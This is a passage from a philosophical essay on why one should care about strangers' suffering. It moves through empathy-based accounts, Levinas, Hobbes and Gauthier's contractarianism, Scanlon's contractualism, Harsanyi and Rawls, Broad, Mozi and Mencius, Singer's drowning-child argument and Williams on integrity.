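But imagine a torturer who feels a little of what his victim feels, wants it to stop, and uses the feeling to decide what to do next. He meets Marshall's conditions for being in touch at least as well as Rahman does, but he doesn't act on that desire, so he isn't well-functioning. His fault is not a failure to perceive the pain. Lerner makes a similar point with an imaginary drug, the Intention-Stopper, which leaves you able to feel compassion but stops you acting on it. If compassion is worth having because it puts us in contact with reality,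 a selfish person could take the drug and have that contact without making the sacrifices. Marshall would need to give a further reason for acting on what one feels.

This torturer is an even harder case for Atiq, because he doesn't turn away. Atiq thinks that for ordinary people, relieving the pain is the only psychologically possible way to keep such unpleasant knowledge. But some people seem to manage it in other ways. A war photographer may watch a man die for an hour, feel terrible throughout, and go on taking pictures. She has kept her knowledge despite great discomfort, which is what intellectual courage is supposed to be. This kind of courage rules out looking away, but it doesn't require someone who can bear the distress to help.

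The nurse who feels nothing at the end of a double shift but still calls the ambulance raises the opposite problem. On both Marshall's and Atiq's accounts she is missing something, since she is neither pained by the man's pain nor holding on to any distress. Neither says that she acts wrongly, and a defender could add that she is relying on what she felt on other nights. But Kant's cold man, who helps from duty, may never have felt much for anyone. If he and the indifferent agent are equally out of touch with the stranger's pain, then we don't hold being out of touch against the indifferent agent.

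### Whose pain it is

If you could feel a stranger's pain directly, you would want it to stop. But you also want your own headaches to stop, and that is hardly concern for others. Atiq answers that a choice is selfish only if it makes essential reference to oneself. A scientist who wants a breakthrough to be hers and not a colleague's is selfish in this sense. Someone with a headache usually just wants *this* to stop, without thinking about whose pain it is.

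This answers the charge of selfishness, but you can want a pain to stop without caring about the person who has it. Jefferson (2019), in *The Moral Significance of Empathy*, distinguishes *empathy*, feeling something similar to what another person feels, from *sympathy*, being sad or worried *for* someone because he is in need. He quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz's example of a drug addict who is euphoric after another dose. Empathy might make you share her joy, but concern makes you worry about her. Similarly, if the man on the station floor passed out, he would have no pain for anyone to share, but he would need the ambulance even more. Marshall can partly deal with this case, because he extends compassion to pain that people will feel later. Even so, a friend sitting with the unconscious man would worry about *him*, and about his pain only because it is his.

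### Why anyone should want this knowledge

Blanchard imagines a faculty that would make him acutely aware of how many blades of grass are on his lawn. Even if that knowledge has some value in itself, he has little reason to want it, but he has good reason to want to be in touch with other people's suffering. He thinks the difference is that suffering matters morally. If so, Marshall cannot use the value of being in touch to explain why we should care about morality without arguing in a circle. Blanchard admits that he can do no better. Marshall accepts that his answer will not move people who don't care about being in touch, but he points out that an answer based on happiness would also fail to move people who don't care about happiness.

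Atiq replies to the lawn example that we criticize people for refusing to believe facts that upset them, but not for forgetting facts that bore them. He thinks turning away from suffering is a fault of the same kind as wishful thinking.

This is a fair criticism of many passengers. Some of them will have moved down the platform to avoid seeing the man, and they could recognize the fault without being told anything about morality. But the indifferent agent has nothing to avoid, because the man doesn't upset her. His pain is to her what the grass is to Blanchard. Atiq suggests that people who feel little should try to imagine what others feel, if only to exercise their intellectual courage. But she could exercise it just as well by reading a letter from her own doctor that she has been afraid to open. His argument therefore works best against people who already feel some distress and would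 rather not.

Jefferson gives knowledge a smaller role. He argues that empathizing with someone who is suffering teaches us how strong one of our reasons to help him is. You might have had a kidney stone twenty years ago and now remember only that it was unpleasant. If you feel some of the man's distress, you may realize that you had been underestimating your reason to stop. This argument assumes that his pain gives you a reason, so it cannot bring anyone to step 3. It does explain how someone who has reached that step can still be badly wrong about how much reason she has to help a stranger in agony.

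Jefferson's view also works better for large numbers of people. If you learn from one person how bad a kidney stone is, you can infer that a thousand other patients have equally strong claims, without having to feel anything for each of them. Marshall needs a more ambitious idea, *long-range compassion*. He compares it to zooming out from a picture, so that your feelings about many people shrink but stay in proportion. On his view, someone who knows of two headaches and would rather relieve the worse one is better in touch with the pair than someone who would not.

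That works well enough for two headaches, but Lerner finds it hard to conceive of one mind whose feelings resemble those of many people at many times, with each of those people somehow present to it. Marshall admits that in complicated cases we could never be in touch with everyone our actions affect, and Lerner objects that Marshall has then given us no reason to be moral in those cases. Human sympathy is also uneven, so our feelings would probably be out of proportion to others' suffering. Atiq accepts full knowledge of others' suffering as an ideal that we approach but never reach, as Kant thought of moral perfection.

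### Face to face

Marshall and Atiq both regard the distance between your experience and the stranger's as a defect in your knowledge. The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas thought the stranger's claim on you depends on that distance. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he used the word *face* for the way another person presents himself, "exceeding the idea of the other in me". Whatever you know about the man on the floor, he is more than that, and he can look up and contradict you. Levinas thought you are answerable to him before you have formed any theory about him.

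Levinas also did not rest the claim on anything that you and the man have in common. Atterton (2025), in *'Without Genus'*, explains that Levinas rejected a shared human essence as the source of our value, and thought instead that responsibility binds individuals to one another. On this view, the torturer may know everything about his victim's feelings and still do wrong, because he treats someone who is facing him as a thing to be known and used.

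This describes the torturer more accurately than calling him ignorant does, but it doesn't give the indifferent agent a reason to care. She can still say that she has looked the victim in the face and noticed no claim. Setiya's *Other People* (2023) draws on Levinas to argue that personal acquaintance plays a part in both love and concern for individuals. You can't love someone you know only by a description such as "the oldest man in Peru". According to the summary on PhilPeople's *Kieran Setiya* page, he also thinks that recent arguments by Johann Frick and Caspar Hare about whom to save depend on a kind of concern that acquaintance makes rational and description alone does not.

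Suppose six miners are trapped, five in one tunnel and one in another. You can dig towards only one tunnel, and you don't know who is where. If you have met one of them, Tom, then for his sake you should dig towards the five, because he is five times as likely to be with them as to be alone. If you had met the others, the same would be true of each of them, so you would have a reason to save the five that didn't involve adding up different people's losses. But suppose you know one miner only as "the man who is alone". If you care about him under that description, you should dig the other way. The argument therefore works only if you care about Tom as Tom, and Setiya thinks this is rational only if you are acquainted with him.

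If claims come from meeting people, though, it is hard to see what claim the victims of a flood in another country have on you. You could also reduce your obligations by staying at home. Levinas saw that he could be misunderstood this way. As *The Experience of Obligation* (2019) explains, his "face" is a metaphor for a person's uniqueness and vulnerability, and he later replaced it with "proximity" so that readers would not think only of someone physically present. He also held that the person in front of you is never the only one, because a *third party*, meaning everybody else, already looks at you through that person's eyes.

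This attractive thought needs an argument, since the man on the floor may not care about anybody else. A more direct reply is that you could meet anyone, and anyone you met would have a claim on you. This reply covers the flood victims, but it changes the theory. A woman on a roof in the flood has never met you, so her claim must come from something already true of her. Acquaintance would then be how we usually come to feel such claims, but it would not create them.

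Animals raise a similar problem. Atterton sees a difficulty for Levinas if the ethical relation holds only between human beings, whereas Marshall could use a wombat as his main example. Most people who found a wombat in a trap would think its pain gave them a reason to open the trap, whether or not it had looked at them.

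## Grounding concern for others in agreement

Levinas thought that the man on the station floor has a claim on you before you have agreed to anything with him. Social contract theorists think instead that people owe one another honesty, restraint and help because they have agreed on rules that require these things, or would agree on them in suitable conditions. If so, the indifferent agent could have a duty to the man to call an ambulance even though she feels nothing for him.

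The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* distinguishes two kinds of social contract theory. *Contractarians* follow Thomas Hobbes and derive morality from a mutually beneficial bargain among self-interested people. *Contractualists* follow Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Kant, and look for principles that people could justify to one another as equals. Contractarians are more ambitious, because they hope to persuade a rational egoist using only what she already believes. Contractualists assume that we owe other people a justification, which the egoist may deny.

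### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that justice consists in keeping covenants. He then answers a character he calls the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, points out that Hobbes was paraphrasing the psalm in which the fool says there is no God. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking them may be called injustice, but he asks whether it might sometimes be reasonable to break one if you would gain by it and had nothing to fear from anyone.

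Suppose you and a neighbour agree to mend each other's roofs before winter. He has finished yours, and his still leaks. The Foole would go home. Hobbes confines his answer to cases like this, where one side has already done its part, and to cases where a government can compel people to perform. He gives two reasons for thinking that the Foole is wrong:

- An act that is likely to ruin you is unreasonable, even if by luck it turns out well.
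- Where no government keeps the peace, nobody can survive without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. Others will accept him as an ally only by mistake, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on their mistakes.

This is a good reason not to cheat openly or often. But someone who cheats in secret doesn't declare that they cheat, and some of other people's mistakes are easy to predict. If your neighbour is old and forgetful and nobody else knows about the agreement, you may be quite safe breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general problem raised by Jean Hampton. If self-interested reasoning leads people to break their agreements before they have a government, the same reasoning should lead them to break the agreement that sets one up.

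Hobbes came closer to a duty to help the needy than his reputation suggests. He condemned anyone who clings to things he does not need but others do, but his reason was that such a person is to blame for the war that follows. That reason does not apply to the man on the station floor, who is in no condition to start a war.

### When cooperation pays

The philosopher David Gauthier wrote in 1967 that nobody could have a non-moral reason for being moral. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) took this back and tried to give the egoist such a reason. He illustrates the egoist's problem with ten people who can each pay $5 towards something that everyone will enjoy. Each payment is worth $1 to each of the ten. If all of them pay, each spends $5 and gets $10 worth of benefit. But whatever the others do, each person saves $5 and loses only $1 by not paying, so ten egoists pay nothing and get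 nothing.

An egoist can reply that she did as well as she could, and that the other nine are the cause of her disappointment. Gauthier agrees that she makes the best choice in each situation, but he argues that her way of choosing affects which situations she finds herself in. People who can tell that she would exploit them will not cooperate with her. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared her with a *constrained maximizer*, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and with nobody else. He gave the possible results of an encounter between two people these values:

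| Your payoff | The other person cooperates | The other person does not |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2/3 | 0 |
| You do not | 1 | 1/3 |

Whatever the other person does, you get 1/3 more by not cooperating. But if you both reason this way, you each get 1/3 instead of the 2/3 you could have had by cooperating.

Whether it pays to be a cooperator depends on three quantities. Let *r* be the share of cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two cooperators who meet recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a non-cooperator who meets a cooperator fools and exploits her. Anyone who neither cooperates successfully nor exploits anybody, and whom nobody exploits, gets 1/3. There are three ways of getting more or less than that:

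- A cooperator meets another cooperator and they recognise each other. This happens to her with probability *r* × *p*, and she gains 1/3.
- A cooperator meets a non-cooperator who fools her. This happens with probability (1 − *r*) × *q*, and she loses 1/3.
- A non-cooperator meets a cooperator and fools her. This happens to him with probability *r* × *q*, and he gains 2/3.

Counting in thirds, the cooperator does better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives the condition:

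*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*

The formula includes the 2 because exploiting someone gains twice as much as cooperating with her. The fraction is the number of non-cooperators for each cooperator, since any of them might exploit her. If half the population cooperates, two cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other (*p*) as a non-cooperator is to fool one of them (*q*). In that case, with *p* at 80 per cent and *q* at 20, a cooperator averages 0.43 and a non-cooperator 0.40. With *p* at 60 and *q* at 30, the cooperator averages only 0.38 and the non-cooperator 0.43. If only one person in ten cooperates, the ratio of *p* to *q* has to exceed 11.

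The argument applies even to someone who will face only one such encounter in her life, so it does not depend on reputation. The cooperator also does not secretly calculate each time whether to cheat. Gauthier calls choosing this disposition "the egoist's last act as an egoist".

An egoist might prefer only to pretend to be a cooperator. Gauthier answers that others may see through the pretence too easily, or that keeping it up may be too great a strain. That is probably true for most of us, but a man who lies unusually well has a higher *q* than his neighbours, and by the same calculation he may do better to go on lying. Franssen (1994) suggests, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, that the argument may work only for one person who joins a population that follows fixed rules rather than choosing rationally. If everyone is still choosing, nobody can treat the share of cooperators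 as given.

Even if it is rational to *become* a cooperator, it may not be rational to act like one when the time comes. Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that temporarily makes him very irrational, so that threats are useless against him. Taking the drug was rational, but that does not make what he does under its influence rational. Similarly, your neighbour may have mended your roof only because he could see that you keep your word. A rational egoist would say that you were wise to become someone who keeps their word, but that keeping it is irrational now that the roof is mended.

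### People with nothing to offer

If Gauthier can meet these objections, a self-interested traveller has some reason to help the man on the floor. Anyone might collapse at a station one night, and the assurance that somebody would stop is worth half an hour's delay. Self-interested people might well agree on a rule of mutual help, and a constrained maximizer would keep it even when nobody was looking, as long as she expected others to keep it too. The rule could even protect a man who is now too old to help anybody, because he could have kept his side of it when he was younger.

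A bargain among self-interested people gives much less protection to someone whose disability has always prevented him from contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those whom such a bargain threatens to leave out, since self-interested people have to gain something from including a person. Eggers explains in *Applied ethics* that an inability to consent does not by itself exclude a baby, because the agreement is hypothetical. Yet few of us think you may let someone drown, when you could save him by getting your sleeve wet, because he will never be able to repay you or retaliate.

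Contractarians have tried to include people whom the bargain would leave out. Lawrence Becker proposed insurance that would guarantee care to everyone who needs it, but people who know they are healthy would not agree to pay the same premiums as people who are already ill. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argued that people who depend on others contribute by trusting them, since trust makes cooperation easier for everybody. Andrew Cohen suggested that those who can bargain might insist on protection for those who cannot. For example, Bob might deal with Jane only if she agrees to respect his dog, which would give Jane duties to the dog. These proposals help some of the excluded, but they do not protect a dog that nobody loves.

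The starting point of the bargain does not help ground concern for others either. Gauthier thought that people would not keep an agreement that rested on earlier coercion, so he required that nobody enter the bargain with gains she made by making others worse off. The indifferent agent satisfies this condition, because the man would have had his kidney stone even if she had never been born.

The terms of the bargain also differ from impartial concern. In 1986 Gauthier held that each person measures her concession as a share of the most she could have claimed, and that rational people keep the largest share conceded as small as possible. Suppose Ann would gain 90 from a joint project if she took all the proceeds, Ben would gain 30 if he did, and they can divide the proceeds in any proportion. Each concedes half, so Ann gains 45 and Ben 15, and neither has to consider whether Ben needs the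 money more.

Above all, on Gauthier's account, your reason for helping the man is that a rule of mutual help benefits you. His pain explains why he would want the rule, but it is not your reason for helping him. Nicholas Southwood objected that someone who broke such a rule would have grounds to be annoyed with herself for acting irrationally, but no grounds for guilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this overlooks the attention to other people's interests that Gauthier builds into the bargain. But a shopkeeper may attend to his customers' interests only because he wants their money. Gauthier expected that people who live by such agreements would come to care about one another for their own sake. Many probably would, as colleagues often become friends, but this prediction leaves open whether someone who never develops those feelings has missed anything.

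### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon, the leading contractualist, does not start from self-interest. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any principles "that no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. At the station, the test works roughly like this:

1. Consider a principle that lets travellers ignore a stranger in agony whenever stopping would delay them.
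2. The man on the floor can object that under this principle he may lie there for hours.
3. Now consider a principle that requires travellers to help when they can do so at small cost.
4. You can object that this principle will cost you half an hour.
5. His objection is much stronger than yours. If you are reasonable, you will see this and withdraw your objection.
6. So nobody can reasonably reject the principle that requires help, and it is wrong to walk past.

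Scanlon defends the general principle that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when you could do so by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that he compares individuals' objections one at a time, so many small complaints cannot together outweigh one serious one. He also allows objections that have nothing to do with welfare. For example, a man in need of help could reject a principle that let travellers ignore people of his race, even if a lottery would have left him waiting just as long.

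The case of the single painkiller is harder. If you keep the drug, the stranger suffers for five hours, and if you give it to him, you suffer for three. He seems to have a stronger objection to a principle that lets you keep it than you have to one that makes you give it up. But three hours of agony is more than a moderate sacrifice, and you might also object to a principle that requires you to give your medicine to anyone who needs it more. Scanlon's test specifies which objections to compare, but you still have to judge how strong they are.

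Scanlon does not make concern for others conditional on their concern in return, as a constrained maximizer does. He holds that people who do not care whether they can justify their conduct to others still have basic rights, including a right to help in dire need. If the indifferent agent were lying on the platform, Scanlon would say that you owed it to her to call an ambulance. A constrained maximizer who knew she was indifferent would have no such reason to call one.

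Someone might accept this account of what is wrong and still ask why she should care. Scanlon answers that living with others on terms they could not reasonably reject is valuable in itself. He calls this relation *mutual recognition* and compares it to friendship. A good answer to why you should be loyal to a friend describes what it is like to have a friend and what a disloyal person is missing. "Because friends are useful" is the wrong kind of answer, and "because friendship requires it" explains very little. Likewise, we can answer her question by describing what it is like to be able to look a stranger in the eye because we have treated him in ways he could accept.

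When you visit a friend in hospital, you think about her and not about the value of friendship, even though that value helps to explain why the visit is worthwhile. Scanlon can likewise say that you call the ambulance for the man's sake, even though the value of your relation to him helps to explain why you should. His answer appeals to people who already feel uncomfortable when they cannot justify themselves, but the indifferent agent feels no such discomfort. Scanlon thinks that she has a reason to care about this relation whether or not she wants it, so here he relies on the same claim about reasons that Williams rejected.

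### Whether the test is circular

Critics say that Scanlon's test is useless because we have to know what is wrong before we can apply it. If someone may reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, the test adds nothing to what we already knew. Scanlon can answer that "it permits something wrong" is not an admissible objection. The person has to point to something the principle does to them, such as leaving them in pain, and comparing this objection with other people's then settles whether the act is wrong.

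The word "reasonably" raises a greater difficulty. The indifferent agent could reject every principle that requires her to help, simply because she would rather not. To rule this out, Scanlon has to say that her objection is unreasonable, because a reasonable person gives weight to other people's objections. Scanlon admits that reasonableness is "an idea with moral content". This matters because he claims to explain what wrongness *is*, as well as to offer a way of telling right from wrong. As Adams (2001) observes, the moral content would not matter much if he were offering only the latter, since such a method may draw on moral judgements.

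Contractualists can fairly reply that a circular explanation can still be informative if the circle is wide enough. But the objection shows where concern for others enters the theory. Someone who is reasonable in Scanlon's sense already thinks that a stranger's agony counts for something when she decides what to do. She accepts step 3 before she applies the test, which helps her work out how much she must do about the agony.

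Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, reads Scanlon as holding that welfare is morally relevant only because a person could reasonably reject any way of reasoning that gave his well-being no weight. But the natural explanation of why he could reasonably reject such reasoning is that his life goes badly when he is in agony, and that this matters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar objection, that torture is wrong because of the suffering, not because the victim could reject a principle that permits it. Contractualists answer that suffering at another person's hands is morally much worse than suffering the same injuries from a lightning strike, because torture is an affront to the victim's dignity. This is plausible for torture, but a kidney stone is much more like lightning, since nobody has done anything to the man on the floor. If his pain gives you a reason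 to stop and help, that reason must come at least partly from the pain itself.

Scanlon need not deny this. He presents contractualism as an account of what we owe to one another, which he says is only part of morality. He thinks we have reason to prevent pain whether or not the creature that feels it can assess reasons. Someone who gives up a career to nurse strangers does more than anyone could reasonably demand, and on Scanlon's view she may have excellent reasons to do it. Concern for animals also depends on this wider part of morality. According to *Contractualism on animals*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, people who tried to agree on rules without prior moral beliefs about animals would not give animals basic rights. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists the treatment of animals and of human beings with limited cognitive abilities among the main objections to the theory.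 Scanlon can still say that the trapped wombat's pain is a reason to open the trap, but he cannot derive that reason from agreement.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Scanlon's contractors know their own circumstances and take account of others because they want to justify themselves. The economist John Harsanyi and the political philosopher John Rawls instead asked what a person would choose for herself if she did not know which person she was.

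Harsanyi, writing in the 1950s, imagined an *impartial observer* who has to rank outcomes as if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected, with that person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. According to the standard theory of rational choice under risk, she should choose the outcome with the highest expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possibility by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a village of three people can afford either a road, which Ana and Ben want, or a clinic for Cal, whose kidneys are failing:

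| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Average | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Clinic | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The observer has a one-in-three chance of being each person, so the road gives her an expected utility of (9 + 9 + 3) / 3 = 7. The clinic gives her 6, so she chooses the road. Because she is equally likely to be anyone, her expected utility always equals the average utility. Harsanyi therefore concluded that moral judgements should rank outcomes by average utility. When the population is fixed, ranking by total utility gives the same order, so he reaches steps 4 and 5 together.

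Harsanyi argues that the numbers already reflect a sensible person's reluctance to risk being Cal, because they come from the observer's preferences among gambles. If she would refuse a one-in-three chance of untreated kidney failure for the sake of a road, then 3 is too high a number for Cal's life without the clinic. Amartya Sen objected that numbers obtained this way represent which gambles a person would accept, and need not measure how well anyone's life goes. If so, a high average does not guarantee much welfare.

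In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they do not know their class, talents, tastes or values, and asked what principles they would choose for the basic institutions of their society. He denied that they could assume an equal chance of being anyone, since they have no evidence about the probabilities. Because the stakes are so high and they will have to live with the result, he thought they would compare the worst positions under each arrangement and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. In the village, they would choose the clinic. His own principles give priority to equal basic liberties, and allow inequalities in income and similar goods only if these benefit the worst off and everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions.

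Harsanyi objected that anyone who always chose by the worst possible outcome could never cross a street, because a car might hit her. Rawls meant his rule only for this unusual choice, and most people would be more cautious about choosing a society than about crossing a street. But both men decided how much the chooser should know, and that decision largely determined the result. Someone who thinks the clinic is the fair choice has a reason to prefer Rawls's description of the chooser's ignorance, but that may be her only reason.

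People behind the veil would agree that the owner should give the painkiller to the stranger. Suppose you do not know which of the two you are. If the owner keeps the drug, you have an even chance of five hours of pain. If he gives it away, you have an even chance of three hours. Giving it away is better both on average and in the worst case. Rawls also thought that people behind the veil would accept a duty to help anyone in need when helping did not require excessive sacrifice, which would cover calling the ambulance.

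### Why step behind the veil?

The indifferent agent knows that she is the healthy traveller and not the sick one. She can agree that she would have chosen a rule of mutual help if she had not known which she would be, and still ask why that gives her a reason to help tonight. Ronald Dworkin pointed out in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. If someone would have sold you her umbrella cheaply yesterday, before she heard the forecast, she does not have to sell it at that price in today's rain.

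Rawls had an answer, though it does not help a traveller who has no commitment to fairness. He thought the veil represents convictions that many of us already hold, for instance that a rule is not fair merely because it suits me, or that nobody deserves to be born rich. He did not think the imaginary choice binds anybody as a promise does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he uses self-interest and ignorance together to represent a commitment to fairness. People who share that commitment can use the veil to find out what it requires. A traveller who wants to be fair but cannot decide what to do with her painkiller may find it very helpful to ask what she would want if she might be either person.

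Gauthier thought Rawls's veil was the wrong place to look for morality. People behind it have nothing to bargain with because they cannot tell themselves apart from anyone else, so one person could choose for everybody. Gauthier objected that this removes the interaction between different people. He wanted principles for people who know their own abilities and interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, he asked what use a moral theory could be unless it showed that its duties are "truly endorsed in each individual's reason". Yet his own principles offered little to people without bargaining power, whereas the veil protects them because those who choose do not know how much power they will have.

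A rational egoist might sometimes choose a rule from behind something like a real veil of ignorance. When she buys her ticket in the morning, she does not know whether she will collapse that night, so it may be in her interest to support a custom of stopping for the sick. By the evening she knows that she is healthy and that her train is about to leave. To keep choosing as though she might be the man on the floor, she would have to disregard the fact that she isn't, and she would do that only if she already thought his pain should matter to her.

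## From some concern to equal concern for everyone

Suppose the traveller accepts step 3, that the man's pain should matter to her, and would call the ambulance for his sake even if she gained nothing. She might still give his pain a tenth of the weight she gives her own, and even less to the pain of someone on the other side of the world. To reach full impartial concern, she would also have to accept step 4, that his suffering gives her as much reason to act as her own would, and step 5, that such reasons add up across people.

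### Broad's circles

Most people accept step 3 but not step 4. Broad compared their position with egoism, pure altruism and neutralism, his name for what amounts to Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence. He thought that by common-sense standards, egoism is grossly immoral, pure altruism is quixotic, and neutralism is too selfish in some ways and too universal in others.

Broad called the common view *self-referential altruism*. It holds that you ought to benefit other people for their own sake, often at some sacrifice to yourself, but that you owe more to people with special relations to you. He pictured each person at the centre of a set of concentric circles. The innermost contains parents, children, close friends and benefactors, and the outermost contains the people and animals to whom you owe only "common humanity". Your duty to your daughter is more urgent than your duty to a stranger if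 you ought to secure a certain minimum for her before you consider him. The higher that minimum is, the more urgent the duty.

Suppose you have one dose of a painkiller. Without it, you would be in pain for one hour, your daughter for two and a stranger for three, and the pain would be equally severe for each of you. A neutralist gives the dose to the stranger, and a self-referential altruist gives it to her daughter. An egoist keeps it, unless watching her daughter suffer would be worse for her than an hour of pain. The altruist wants her daughter to be out of pain, so her motive is not egoistic.

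Broad noticed that the common view is more than a bias towards one's own side, because people apply it to their opponents too. In 1942, when he was writing, an Englishman could still think that a German ought to make sacrifices for Germany, even if this harmed England, and a German could think the same about Englishmen. Broad took this as a sign that the obligation was genuine. It is weak evidence, because a principle can apply to everyone and still be arbitrary, such as the principle that people should serve those who share their eye colour.

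He also described how the common view could have spread even if it were false. A society whose members made sacrifices for the group would tend to defeat one whose members did not, as well as one whose members would do as much for foreigners as for each other. After enough wars, the surviving societies would approve of altruism within certain limits and disapprove of it beyond them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer made a similar debunking argument seventy years later, with natural selection in place of conquest. Broad concluded only that the popularity of self-referential altruism does not refute neutralism.

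### Mozi and Mencius

Chinese philosophers were arguing about this more than two thousand years ago. The followers of Mozi, who taught in the fifth century BCE, defended *jian ai*, translated as "universal love" or "inclusive care". In one chapter of their book, *兼愛下* (available with an English translation from the Chinese Text Project), Mozi blames war, robbery and oppression on partiality. He argues that no one would attack other people's states and families if everyone regarded them as they regard their own.

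He then imagines a man who is leaving for a war or a distant country, may not come back, and has to leave his family in a friend's care. The man can choose between two friends. The partial one cannot care for a friend as he does for himself, so he would not feed the man if he were hungry or nurse him if he were ill. The other cares for his friends as he does for himself, and for their parents as he does for his own. Mozi says that nobody is foolish enough to choose the partial friend, so even people who argue against universal love choose it in practice.

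According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Mohists offered a false choice, because their partial friend cares about nobody outside his own circle and they never seriously considered someone who cares about everyone to different degrees. The example may even favour such a person. If you were going to war, you might well prefer a friend who would put your children ahead of the neighbours' over one who would share your grain equally with the whole village. Your choice would also show only what you wanted for your family, not how your friend ought to treat everyone else.

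Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, agreed that strangers matter but denied that people should care about everyone equally. In the University of Idaho's *The Book of Mencius*, he says that anyone who saw an infant about to fall into a well would be upset, and not because they wanted to please its parents. Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 28 of This Is the Way*, from a podcast on Chinese philosophy, quotes him as saying that impartial caring means having no father, and that to have no father and no ruler is to be an animal.

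A Mohist named Yi Zhi offered Mencius a compromise: we should care for everyone equally but begin with our parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really thought people feel the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for their own nephew. He said that Heaven gives living things one root, while Yi Zhi gives them two. The podcast's notes suggest that the two roots are human nature and doctrine. On that reading, concern for others grows out of love for one's family, and a theory of equal care tries to add a kind of concern that does not develop from that love. Mencius had noticed that Yi Zhi gave his own parents a lavish funeral although Mohists recommended plain ones.

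The funeral shows how hard it is to live by equal care, but people often fall short of true principles. According to the encyclopedia, *ai* in Mohist texts usually means a dispassionate concern for someone's welfare, which does not require feeling the same towards a nephew and a neighbour's baby. The later Mohists held that we should care equally for everyone but benefit some people more than others, partly because devoted sons and kind fathers are part of what makes a society go well. A Mohist could therefore feed his own father first but, unlike Mencius, he would have no reason to do so if the practice of putting fathers first stopped doing good overall.

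### The child in the pond

In November 1971, about nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost about £464 million, and the world had so far given about £65 million. Singer, in *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries could not justify their response:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
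2. If you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, you morally ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving away money that they would otherwise spend on things such as clothes they do not need.
4. Those things are not of comparable moral importance.
5. So they ought to give the money away, and it is wrong not to.

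To illustrate the second premise, Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. You ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though your clothes will get muddy. He also offered a weaker version of the premise, which requires you to prevent something *very* bad only when you can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thought this version was enough to support his conclusion about Bengal.

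Singer held that it makes no moral difference whether the person you can help is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away. Distance might affect how well you know what someone needs, or whether your help will arrive, but relief organisations had largely removed those obstacles. He also held that your duty is no weaker because millions of other people could help too. Even if £5 from everyone would be enough, he argued, you could stop at £5 only if everyone else really gave £5. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) reported that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed his claim about distance in itself. His critics had objected instead that we owe more to our families, friends and fellow citizens.

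A self-referential altruist, who thinks we owe more to family and friends than to strangers, can accept Singer's pond case and would also save the drowning child. If distance is irrelevant, a nearby stranger counts the same as a distant one. But both are in Broad's outermost circle, so this supports only impartiality among strangers. It doesn't settle how much a stranger's life counts against a daughter's or one's own.

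That depends on what counts as being "of comparable moral importance". If your own pain is as important as anyone else's equal pain, then the second premise already contains step 4. Singer saw that you might then have to keep giving until a further gift would cause you and your dependants as much suffering as it prevented. If you may treat your daughter's pain as more important than a stranger's, you can accept the premise and stop much sooner. Because the rescue at the pond requires so little sacrifice, it does not help us choose between these readings. A *Study Guide* to the essay lists *repeatability* as an objection. People who would ruin one pair of shoes without hesitating are less sure what they would owe if they passed a drowning child every morning for the rest of their lives.

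### A life of one's own

Bernard Williams thought that impartial morality could require people to give up what makes their lives their own. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he imagined George, a chemist with small children who cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it more eagerly. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this treats George's convictions as one more thing to weigh, when he has built his life around them. If George must drop them whenever doing so would produce a better outcome overall, his actions no longer express what he cares about most. Williams called this an attack on George's *integrity*.

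In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams added that people's deepest commitments give them a reason to go on living. He thought it could be unreasonable to expect someone to give up such a commitment for the sake of the impartial good.

The refugees in Bengal had commitments too, and starvation would have ended all of them. An impartialist can therefore agree with Williams about how much such commitments matter and count everyone's. Williams would answer that George cannot live by his own commitments while treating them as merely some among millions. This is plausible, and it supports letting people give some extra weight to their own lives. It does not establish how much, and it justifies protecting a vocation or a marriage far more than it justifies spending money on clothes.

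In a related argument about self-improvement, Cottingham (2010) says in *Impartiality and Ethical Formation* that each of us is the steward of talents that nobody else can develop. He compares a person's abilities to a key that fits only one lock, which only she can reach, so it makes no sense to ask whether the key would be better used elsewhere. But developing a talent takes time, and we can sensibly ask whether a pianist's four hours a day would do more good in a hospital. If she stops practising, something irreplaceable will be lost, but the same is true if a child dies.

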